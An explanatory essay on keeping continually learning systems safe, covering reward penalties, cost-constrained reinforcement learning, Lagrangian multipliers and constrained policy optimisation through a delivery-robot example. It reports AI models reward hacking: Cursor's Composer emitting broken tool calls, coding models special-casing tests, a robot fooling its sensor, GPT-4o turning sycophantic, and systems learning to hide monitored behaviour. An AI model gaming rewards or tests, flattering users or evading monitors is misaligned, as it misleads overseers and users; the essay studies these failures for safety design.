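# Keeping learning systems safe while they adapt: reward penalties, symbolic rules and restricted exploration

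## How a system that keeps learning can become unsafe

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Engineers train and test most such systems, then release a copy that no longer changes. Other systems keep learning after release, from their users, their surroundings or the results of their own actions. They can adjust to conditions that nobody foresaw and correct faults that testing missed, but they can also lose the behaviour that made them acceptable. Unsafe adaptation is a change, learned in use, that makes a system break a safety or ethical limit it used to stay within, or should stay within.

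Regulators already distinguish between systems that keep learning and those that don't. In its glossary of AI terms, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, defines a "locked" model as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. A continual-learning model has a defined process for changing its behaviour, so the same input can produce different outputs before and after an update. *Recital 12* to the EU's AI Act defines "adaptiveness" after deployment as self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

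Safety test results for a locked model apply for as long as it runs, but results for a system that keeps learning describe only the version tested, which may soon be replaced. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, uses live user interactions to adjust the weights of its Composer model, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. It produces a new version every five hours, or more than thirty a week.

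### The learning loop

Much of the research on keeping adaptive systems safe comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number), and updates itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. It repeats this cycle for as long as it is learning.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a work site by one of two routes. It earns a reward of 10 for each delivery by the long route and 12 for each delivery by a shortcut, which saves time but crosses a path that people use. Each trip on the shortcut has a probability p = 0.05 of a near miss with a person, while the long route has no near misses. Some months later, fewer people use the path, and p drops to 0.02. The site's managers tolerate one near miss per 100 deliveries. The robot starts without any of these numbers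 and can learn about the routes only by driving them.

The standard mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process, (S, A, P, r). S is the set of states, or situations, the system can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The system chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and an update changes the network's weights.

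Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total of future rewards:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1. Most of this notation is unnecessary for the robot, since each delivery is one choice followed by one reward, and its expected return per delivery is 10 or 12.

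So the robot learns to take the shortcut. Nothing has malfunctioned. Near misses do not appear in the reward, and 12 is more than 10. To bring them in, researchers often add a cost, a second number c(s, a) that counts harm or rule-breaking and stays apart from the reward. The expected total cost has the same form as the expected return, with c in place of r, and the designer sets a cost limit d:

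maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

If each near miss has a cost of 1, the expected cost per delivery is 0.05 on the shortcut and 0 on the long route, and the managers' tolerance becomes a limit of d = 0.01. The shortcut's expected cost is five times the limit at first and still twice the limit after the path has emptied.

A system learns nothing about actions it never takes, so it must sometimes try an action whose result is uncertain. This is called exploration. A common method, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the best record so far.

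### What can change

In a simple robot, learning changes the weights. Agents built on language models, which plan in text and call software tools, can change in more ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent by four components: the underlying model, its context (the prompt and the stored memory), its tools, and the architecture that decides which part runs when. A self-evolving agent uses the record of what it did and the feedback it got to change one or more of these components. The survey counts only changes that persist and alter later behaviour, so an instruction that shapes one reply and then disappears is not an adaptation. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists nearly the same components: model, memory, tools and workflow.

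The same trend is appearing in robots. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a robot's learned weights from its "harness", which includes prompts, memory, skills and controller code. They track both because a capability can be in either.

A system with frozen weights can therefore still drift. If the delivery robot writes "shortcut clear" in a log after nineteen uneventful trips and reads that entry before the twentieth, it has adapted even though its weights have not changed. The FDA's definition covers this case because neither the parameters nor the configuration of a locked model can change.

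### Four sources of unsafe adaptation

A learning system can become unsafe because its reward is wrong or incomplete. The robot's reward leaves people out, so the more reliably it learns to find the highest-reward route, the more often it crosses the path. Composer had a similar problem in live use. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model learned to avoid negative rewards by emitting broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking needless questions. The same training loop also produced improvements Cursor wanted. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A system can therefore improve on the measures its developers track while also learning to exploit flaws in its reward.

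A system that learns in service can also reinforce its own biases, because its outputs become part of its later training data. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn will have to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

A changed environment can make a system unsafe even when its reward is well designed. In a nonstationary environment, P and r depend on conditions that shift while the system is in use, so a policy that is right under one set of conditions can be wrong under the next. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that meets unfamiliar terrain and weather while its own parts, which count as part of the environment, wear out. Freezing the system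 doesn't prevent the problem, since a locked model's performance can also degrade when the data it receives drift away from the data it learned from. Improvements in the environment can cause trouble too. When p falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the site has become safer, but any safeguard tuned to the old figure is now based on a wrong number.

A system that keeps learning can also forget. It uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that fits today's data also changes weights that earlier behaviour depended on. If today's data contain nothing from the old situation, nothing in the update preserves the old behaviour. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Unlike a change in the environment, forgetting removes behaviour that would still be right, which causes problems when the old conditions return.

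Coursey and colleagues write the requirement down as two conditions. For every earlier set of conditions k, the present policy π should earn nearly what the best policy for k earned when the system trained there:

V_r,k(π) ≥ V_r,k(π_k*) − η

Here π_k* is that earlier best policy and η is the amount of forgetting the designer will accept. The expected cost must also stay within its limit, V_c,k(π) ≤ d_k, under both the earlier and the present conditions. Keeping these requirements separate matters because a robot could keep its skill at deliveries but lose its caution around people, and a test that measured only deliveries would not detect the loss. Coursey and colleagues found that, in simulated robots, existing methods generally failed to stay within safety limits and prevent forgetting at the same time.

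The remaining source of harm is exploration itself. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods ignore the risk of the actions they pick, and that random exploration can end in damage or injury. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss for its first 100 deliveries takes the shortcut about 50 times and has 2.5 near misses on average, when only one is tolerated, before its policy has improved. Even a cautious robot can be misled, because near misses are rare. At p = 0.05, the chance of 20 shortcut trips in a row without a near miss is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a robot with that record has no evidence that the shortcut is dangerous.

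In a changing environment, a system never quite finishes exploring. The robot can learn that the path has become quieter only by using the shortcut again or by getting the information from another source.

### Soft and hard constraints

The managers' tolerance of one near miss per 100 deliveries is a soft constraint, meaning that it must hold on average but single violations are possible. If a policy sits exactly on the limit, with an independent 1% chance of a near miss on each delivery, the chance of at least one near miss in 100 deliveries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. The policy still meets its limit when two or more occur, because the limit applies to the average. A manager who reads "one per hundred" as the maximum for every set of 100 deliveries has a different constraint in mind from the one in the formula.

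A hard constraint must hold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a safety limit. The familiar one bounds the expected total cost. One of the strictest requires that the cost at every single step stay under a threshold with probability 1:

Pr[ c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for every step h

where ξ is the threshold. With near misses as the cost and ξ = 0, such a rule forbids the shortcut for any p above zero, whatever the shortcut pays.

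A limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during a whole run, the 63% figure above, falls between these. That probability is hard to work with directly, but Wachi and colleagues note that it can never exceed the expected number of violations. Engineers can therefore limit the expected number instead, which is more cautious. Keeping the expected number of near misses in 100 deliveries below 0.05 is enough to keep the chance of any near miss below 5%, though this limit is twenty times stricter than what the managers asked for.

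Hard limits are even more demanding when the system keeps learning, because it must never forget any safety-critical behaviour, even briefly. Coursey and colleagues chose soft constraints for their study partly for this reason.

### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

A limit also needs a period over which it applies. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return while ensuring reasonable performance, or respect for safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Which period matters depends on where the robot trains. Collisions in a simulator hurt nobody, so only the final policy has to be safe, but if the robot trains on the site, every trial has to be safe too. Zhou and colleagues note that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience.

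A system that never stops learning has no final policy whose safety could be guaranteed. Risk also accumulates over rounds of learning. If the chance of a violation in round k is at most δ_k, the chance of at least one violation over all the rounds is at most the sum of the δ_k, a bound that Zhou and colleagues apply to self-improving robots. For fifty rounds with a limit of 1% each, the bound is 50%. If the rounds were independent and each carried the full 1% risk, the actual chance would be about 40%. Returning to an earlier policy, as software engineers do with a bad release, does not repair broken parts or undo injuries to people.

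### Where a limit can act

In 2015 safe reinforcement learning had no established classification, and García and Fernández proposed one with two branches. Methods in the first branch change the objective, which is the quantity the system learns to maximize, while those in the second keep the objective and change how the system explores.

In an example they take from a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger, changing the objective changes which policy a learner picks. Two policies have almost the same expected return, 311 and 310 (plus an identical small term for both). An ordinary learner picks the first. In the worst case, that policy returns 44 while the second still returns 310, so a learner that maximises the worst-case return picks the second. Besides worst-case objectives, this branch includes objectives that trade return against a measure of risk, and objectives with constraints such as the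 cost limit d.

Methods that change exploration either give the system outside knowledge or use a measure of risk to guide its trials. The outside knowledge can come from a starting policy, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice during learning. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, which reduced crashes during learning. García and Fernández acknowledge that the two branches overlap, because a learner with a new objective will also explore differently.

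Their scheme has no separate category for limits on the size of an update or for symbolic rules outside the learner. Classifying methods by where they act in the learning loop makes these distinctions. A designer can act on the reward, by subtracting a penalty for each near miss or by holding the expected cost under a limit. (In systems that learn by reducing an error score, called the loss, the penalty is added to the loss instead.) A cap on the update leaves the reward unchanged and limits how far one round of learning may move the policy from its previous version. A rule layer between the policy and the world checks each chosen action. The policy may keep proposing the shortcut, but the layer blocks it or substitutes the long route. Limits on exploration determine which uncertain actions the system may try and under what conditions, so the robot might test the shortcut only at hours when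 the path is empty.

Safeguards at these places in the loop work better against some sources of trouble than others. A penalty corrects a reward that left out harm, but the robot learns from it only after encountering that harm. A cap on updates slows both forgetting and useful adaptation. A rule layer stops a bad action regardless of what proposed it, provided the layer's information about the site is correct. Limits on exploration prevent harm during trials, but the robot may never find out how much quieter the path has become.

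## Penalties for unsafe behaviour in the reward

The simplest way to make a learning system take account of harm is to subtract the harm from its reward. The designer chooses a penalty weight β and trains the system on a changed reward:

r′ = r − βC

where r is the original reward and C is the cost. For the delivery robot, C is 1 on a trip with a near miss and 0 on any other trip. With β = 60, an uneventful trip on the shortcut still earns 12, a trip with a near miss earns 12 − 60 = −48, and the long route earns 10 every time.

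Adding a penalty to the reward leaves the rest of the learning loop unchanged. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, show that with a fixed penalty weight the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process, with a different reward. They describe the weight as the "price" of a violation. A system that maximises reward will commit a violation whenever it gains more reward from it than the penalty takes away.

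### Setting the weight

A near miss happens on a fraction p of shortcut trips, so the penalised reward of the shortcut averages 12 − βp. The long route is better when

12 − βp < 10, or βp > 2

The 2 is the extra reward for taking the shortcut. At p = 0.05, any weight above 40 is enough. With β = 60, the shortcut is worth 12 − 3 = 9, so the robot takes the long route.

When the path empties and p falls to 0.02, the weight needed rises to 100. The shortcut is now worth 12 − 1.2 = 10.8. If the robot still tries it now and then, its average reward for the shortcut will climb past 10 and it will switch. Although each crossing is now safer, the robot then has two near misses per 100 deliveries, twice the tolerated rate, where before it had none. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, but the designer's choice of β = 60 makes the shortcut worth taking at any near-miss rate below 2/60, or one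 in 30 trips, and the managers tolerate only one in 100.

A weight of 200 would match the managers' figure, because the break-even point is then 2/200 = 0.01. This holds only while the shortcut earns exactly 2 more than the long route. If the reward for a shortcut delivery rises to 14, the break-even point moves to 4/200 = 0.02 and the robot can exceed the limit again.

A weight of 200 also wastes some of what the managers allow. At p = 0.02 they would accept a robot that used the shortcut for every second delivery, since it would have one near miss per 100 deliveries and earn 11 on average. No fixed weight reliably produces that policy. If the robot takes the shortcut on a fraction q of its deliveries, its average penalised reward is

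10 + q(2 − βp)

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is q = 0 or q = 1, unless βp is exactly 2, in which case every q does equally well. Near the break-even point, a tiny change in p moves the robot from never using the shortcut to always using it. One response is to adjust the weights automatically during learning.

The same comparison works for tasks with many steps. An unsafe policy stops paying when

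β > [V_r(unsafe) − V_r(safe)] / [V_c(unsafe) − V_c(safe)]

which is the extra reward from behaving unsafely divided by the extra cost. With many unsafe policies available, the weight has to exceed the largest of these ratios.

So far, the robot's averages have been treated as known, but a real robot has to estimate them. García and Fernández discuss a method that subtracts a multiple of the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash. The learner has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate that probability, and raising β doesn't speed up the estimate.

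The choice of risk measure matters as much as the weight it is given. García and Fernández write the general form as expected return minus β times a measure of risk, and a common measure is the variance of the return. With the delivery robot's original reward, a variance penalty would have no effect, because the shortcut returns 12 every time, near miss or not, and so has zero variance. Variance also counts unexpectedly good results as risk and can understate rare but severe events.

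### Ethical aims as reward terms

Near misses are easy to count, but researchers have also tried to turn broader ethical aims into reward terms. They have mostly used multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a list of numbers, one for each aim. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a list to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. One policy "Pareto-dominates" another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The robot's routes score (12, −0.05) and (10, 0) on deliveries and safety, so neither dominates the other and somebody has to decide how to choose between them. Vamplew (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a single-number reward may be a poor way to align a system when values or stakeholders conflict, because combining the aims into one number means settling those conflicts in advance.

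A weighted sum, such as r − βC, lets a large enough gain on one aim make up for a loss on another. Strict priority prevents this by comparing policies on the ethical aim first and using the task reward only to break ties, so the robot takes the long route whenever p is above zero.

In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved that a weighted sum can reproduce strict priority if the weight is large enough. They use three rewards. R₀ is for the task, R_N is negative when the system breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. An "ethical" policy scores as high as any policy can on both R_N and R_E. An "ethical-optimal" policy earns the most task reward among the ethical ones. The system then trains on a single reward:

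R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

The proof is short. An unethical policy scores worse than an ethical one on the ethical part of the reward, so a large enough w makes it score worse overall. A finite problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, so some w is large enough for all the unethical ones. The paper calls calculating such a weight an "ethical embedding".

Their worked example is a game in which garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, move it aside without hitting anyone, or push it into a bin. The algorithm first finds every policy that is best for some value of w:

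| Policy | Task R₀ | Norms R_N | Praise R_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Only avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Each boundary is the weight at which two policies tie. The first two tie when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, which gives w = 0.24, and the last two when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, which gives w = 0.7. A weight of 0.5 would have produced an agent that broke no norms but left the garbage lying around. With a weight just above 0.7, an agent trained by a standard method learned to use the bin.

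Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the result to several values in a fixed order of importance. For two values, their formula sets the weight to the maximum of the ratio given earlier, over all states and all policies that fall short on the more important value, plus a small margin. For the robot, this gives just over 2/0.05 = 40, and just over 100 once p has dropped. The ratio 2/p grows without bound as p approaches zero, so no single weight enforces strict priority at every possible p. Their program handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but computing time grew exponentially with the number of values. A later version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu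 and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a simulated autonomous vehicle, with safety, comfort and the vehicle's own goal as the values. The vehicle's behaviour changes when the designer changes the order of the values.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The problem must have finitely many states and actions. Someone must already have turned the ethical aims into correct rewards, a step that the 2021 paper does not cover. At least one policy must satisfy all the ethical aims together, so the 2021 theorem would not apply if every rescue required breaking a norm. The calculation also requires a description of how the environment responds to each action, which the robot on the work site doesn't have. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and a neural network trained for a limited time may learn a worse one.

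### The computed weight on a delivery task

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tested the embedding on a task much like the robot's. A simulated agent carries a package across a narrow bridge on a 7-by-7 grid. It can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out.

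The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when it considered only runs from the usual starting position. Guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every state required a weight of 3.56, nearly seven times as large. In the most demanding state, the agent stood beside its destination and had to turn back for a rescue.

In 1,000 test runs, an agent trained with a weight of 3.45 made every delivery, pushed nobody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 runs where someone fell in. Dargasz's own design, which reasons from explicit rules and always puts rescue first, pushed someone during 44 of its 1,000 runs. The penalised agent had learned that it had time to let the bridge clear before going to help.

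It had also learned where one person would fall in, and it went there to wait before the accident. Such specific knowledge can easily fail when the map changes. On another map, with the dangerous spot on the shore, a newly trained agent rescued the person in all 877 runs that required it. Dargasz then moved the spot to a bridge without retraining the agent, which made only 61 rescues in 791 such runs. In a second pair of maps, a person stood permanently on one of two bridges. When the person was moved to the other bridge, the agent trained before this change pushed them off in 195 of 1,000 runs and completed only 477 deliveries.

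The weight explains little of this collapse. When the dangerous spot moved, the weight that the algorithm recommended rose only from 1.95 to 2.2. The agent failed mainly because it had memorised a single map. Dargasz says that training on more varied maps could in principle have prevented the failures. The rule-based agent also struggled, with 99 rescues in 396 runs until Dargasz retrained one of its networks. Still, each changed map required a new weight, and calculating it soon became too slow. On a 9-by-9 map with three bridges and four people, the calculation exceeded a two-hour limit.

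Dargasz also objects to the points at which an agent's behaviour switches. An agent trained on a weighted reward might reverse its priorities when the chance of drowning at each step rises from 0.1 to 0.11, although the difference has little moral importance. Dargasz presents this as an argument, not a measured result, but the delivery robot's behaviour switches in the same way at one near miss in 30 trips, a threshold nobody on the site deliberately chose.

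Weighting the ethical reward heavily enough to give it strict priority can also make an agent behave less sensibly. In one map, the agent went straight to a person in the water who was in no danger of drowning, although a slightly longer route would have let it deliver its package first. When Dargasz placed the agent next to its destination, it walked around that square instead of stepping on it, probably because a delivery ended the training run and with it any chance of a rescue reward. A real robot would go on to its next parcel, so this fault came from the training set-up, but it appeared only when the ethical reward was large.

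### Harms missing from the cost

A penalty covers only what the designer has put into C. If C counts only near misses, the robot can damage parcels by braking too hard, or block a fire exit while it waits, without lowering its reward.

A reward often differs from the intended rule in small ways that are hard to spot. One network in Dargasz's rule-based agent was trained to keep people on the bridge safe, with a penalty for pushing someone off. The intended rule was stricter and prohibited entering or moving along the bridge while somebody was on it. The network learned to avoid pushes but still entered occupied bridges, because entering carried no penalty. Another network was rewarded only once nobody was left in the water. It learned to rescue the nearest person first, while the rule called for helping whoever had fallen in first. Both networks learned what their rewards specified, and a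 count of pushes and rescues would reveal neither fault, so a designer who tests a system with the same measure used in training can miss them.

Increasing a penalty's weight doesn't discourage a harm that the penalty leaves out, since any multiple of zero is zero. It can even push the system away from a listed harm and towards an unlisted one.

### Gaming the measured cost

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer intended, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken tool calls. A safety term can be hacked in the same way because the system observes only a measurement of harm. Suppose the robot's proximity sensor counts the near misses, and the robot finds a way of driving that makes the sensor miss half of them. At β = 60 and a true rate of 0.05, the average penalty falls from 3 to 1.5. The shortcut is now worth 10.5, more than the long route, so the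 robot takes it. It has five near misses per 100 deliveries, but the log shows two or three. The robot can learn this without understanding sensors, as long as it tries the new way of driving by chance and gets more reward.

The best recent evidence comes from language models that learn to write code, where the reward usually depends on passing automatic tests. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that could be cheated, and reported the results in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They measured the effect on separate tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or writing special cases for the tests. The share of tasks the model passed this way rose from 3% to 38%.

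They also first trained copies of the model on a written set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. These models also learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and adding a reward for following the rules during the later training did not reduce the cheating. In a second experiment, the main reward favoured answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. The untreated model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The rule-trained models were at 60% by then and had caught up by step 120. With a reward for rule-following added, they still reached 65%.

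In the second experiment, the extra reward applied to other prompts, and the harmful answers still earned full reward. The experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour in one place does little to offset a reward for bad behaviour in another, which matters for any system whose safety term covers only part of its work. It does not test a penalty on the harmful answers themselves, so it is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem.

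Reward hacking also spreads beyond the task where a model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a small testbed, first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning, and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of reward hacking rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 after both stages. Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.03 after the examples and 0.17 after reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused most of the increase in that model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also links reinforcement learning to more hacking. It compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than V3.

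*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) may have the most relevant result for systems that adapt in use. It tested five models in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, and instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. A model that kept its memory between games tended to cheat again once it had started, so a single successful hack could affect many later games.

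Penalising whatever a monitor detects can also teach a system to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Dilution by a new reward term

A penalty can lose its effect when someone changes another part of the reward, perhaps without checking the safety term. Suppose the site starts passing customers' ratings to the robot, and faster deliveries add 1.5 to the reward on average. With p = 0.05 and β still at 60, the shortcut is then worth 12 + 1.5 − 3 = 10.5, so the robot takes it. To keep the robot on the long route, β would have to rise above 3.5/0.05 = 70.

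OpenAI described a similar problem in 2025. In late April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a set of reward signals whose relative weights shape their behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened its influence. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the ratings probably also encouraged sycophancy.

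Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The automated evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just become a reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would be expected to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

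OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and reported no test of the same update without the ratings, so it is not known how much of the shift came from the new signal. The arithmetic behind the explanation is still sound, because a term's influence in a weighted sum depends on every other term. Teams that add a reward signal therefore need to repeat their safety tests even if they leave the safety signal unchanged.

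### Why designers still use penalties

A designer can add a penalty with one line of code, and it works with any standard learning algorithm. The penalty can be based on anything that produces a number, such as a proximity sensor. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a theorem prover that checks actions against written norms.

A penalty also needs no model of the environment. The delivery robot needs only a record of when near misses happened to update its averages, not the value of p or a description of how people move around the site. Calculating a weight with a guarantee does require a model, which is why most designers choose the weight by trial and error. If p rises again, a robot that is using the shortcut will return to the long route without anyone stepping in, but only after more near misses with people have brought its average below 10.

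Perhaps the best argument for penalties is that they change the policy itself. A system that has learned to avoid a harm can plan around it from the start, whereas one whose bad actions are merely blocked may keep attempting them. On some of Dargasz's maps, a person stands permanently on one bridge. An agent that had learned its route without any safeguard and was then blocked from that bridge kept trying to cross it and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. The agent trained with the weighted reward used the free bridge, made all 1,000 deliveries and pushed nobody. The blocked agent did equally well once Dargasz had trained it with the block in place, because it could then learn to go the other way.

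## Cost limits with self-adjusting penalties

A designer can give the learning algorithm the cost limit and let it find the penalty weight. The problem is then a constrained Markov decision process, in which the algorithm maximises the expected reward while keeping each expected cost within its limit, V_c(π) ≤ d. For the robot, with p = 0.02 and d = 0.01, the best policy is the mix that no fixed weight could reliably produce. It takes the shortcut on half of its deliveries (q = 0.5) and earns an average reward of 11.

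For small problems with a known model, linear programming is a standard way to calculate the best policy. Kushwaha and colleagues trace this use of linear programming to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. The calculation solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state, which works because reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Altman also showed that the best policy may have to randomise, as the robot's does. A system that learns while operating has no such model, so it needs a method that works from measured costs.

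### How the weight adjusts

The usual method starts from a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is a penalty weight that the algorithm changes as it learns. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises the penalised reward r − λc. For the robot,

L = 10 + q(2 − λp) + λd

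At p = 0.02, the best choice for any λ below 100 is q = 1, which gives L = 12 − 0.01λ. Above 100, the best choice is q = 0, which gives L = 10 + 0.01λ. The two lines meet at λ = 100, where L has its lowest value, 11, which is also the most the robot can earn within the limit.

The match is not a coincidence. A policy within the limit has V_c(π) − d at or below zero, so its L is at least as large as its reward. The maximum of L is therefore an upper bound on what any permitted policy can earn, and the algorithm looks for the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. Under mild conditions, such as finitely many states and actions, the lowest bound equals the best permitted reward. The slope of the bound with respect to λ is d − V_c(π), and a step downhill gives the update rule:

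λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

where η is the step size. The algorithm trains the policy on r − λc, measures the cost, adjusts λ and repeats. Taking the maximum with zero stops λ from turning negative, which would reward harm.

Like a fixed weight, λ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. At λ = 100, raising the limit from 0.010 to 0.011 would let the robot earn 0.1 more per delivery. λ also adjusts when the rewards change. If a shortcut delivery earned 14 instead of 12, λ would rise to 200 and q would stay at 0.5, whereas a fixed weight would need resetting by hand.

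The rule also lowers λ when the robot has fewer near misses than the limit allows, until the shortcut's reward outweighs its penalty again. The limit permits ten near misses per 1,000 deliveries by design, and the update pushes the robot towards that number.

At exactly λ = 100 the two routes tie, as they can with a fixed weight, so the multiplier doesn't make the robot split its trips evenly. A robot that always picks the better route takes the shortcut while λ is below 100, which raises λ, and the long route while λ is above 100, which lowers it. The robot therefore meets the limit only on average over many updates.

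### The cost of a slow multiplier

While p was 0.05, the multiplier would have settled at 2/0.05 = 40, with the robot taking the shortcut for one delivery in five. Then the path empties and p falls to 0.02. At λ = 40 the shortcut is now worth 12 − 0.8 = 11.2, so the robot takes it every time. If η is 100 and the algorithm updates λ once per 1,000 deliveries, each update adds an average of 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 1, and λ takes 60 updates to reach 2/0.02 = 100. During those 60,000 deliveries the robot has about 1,200 near misses, twice the 600 that the limit allowed, even though the path has become safer.

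The size of the excess doesn't depend on p. Each update moves λ by η times the excess cost per delivery, so with n deliveries between updates the total excess is

n(λ_new − λ_old)/η = 1,000 × 60/100 = 600

A step size of 1,000 would cut the excess to 60, but chance would also move λ more. The number of near misses in 1,000 shortcut trips typically varies by four or five around its average of 20. That moves λ by about 0.4 when η is 100 and by about 4 when η is 1,000.

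If p later returns to 0.05, the multiplier λ is too high instead of too low. The robot keeps to the long route for 60 updates while λ falls, and makes fewer deliveries than it could have within the limit.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy near its limit throughout training. Their algorithm does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. Each time, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that differ only slightly from the present policy π_k and whose predicted cost is within the limit:

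V_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

A_c(s, a) is the cost advantage, or how much more cost action a leads to in state s than the current policy's average action. The algorithm estimates it in states that the current policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes. If the current policy exceeds the limit by so much that no small change can satisfy it, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

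Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For the delivery robot, each delivery is a single choice, so γ is effectively 0 and the error term vanishes. The bound is loose in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an overshoot of 140.

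The method did much better in simulation than this bound would suggest. Achiam and colleagues trained a point-like robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid on tasks such as running in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. Constrained policy optimisation held the cost close to its limit in all the tasks. With a self-adjusting multiplier, the cost usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point-like robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

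### Controlling the multiplier

Constrained policy optimisation is harder to program than a multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) noted in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that simple multiplier methods had since done as well as it or better in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They tried to fix the multiplier's main fault, its tendency to oscillate. The ordinary update sums all past excesses over the cost limit, which engineers call integral control. It responds late because the sum takes time to build up, and it keeps the penalty high after the excess has gone.

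Their remedy comes from the PID controllers (proportional, integral, derivative) common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

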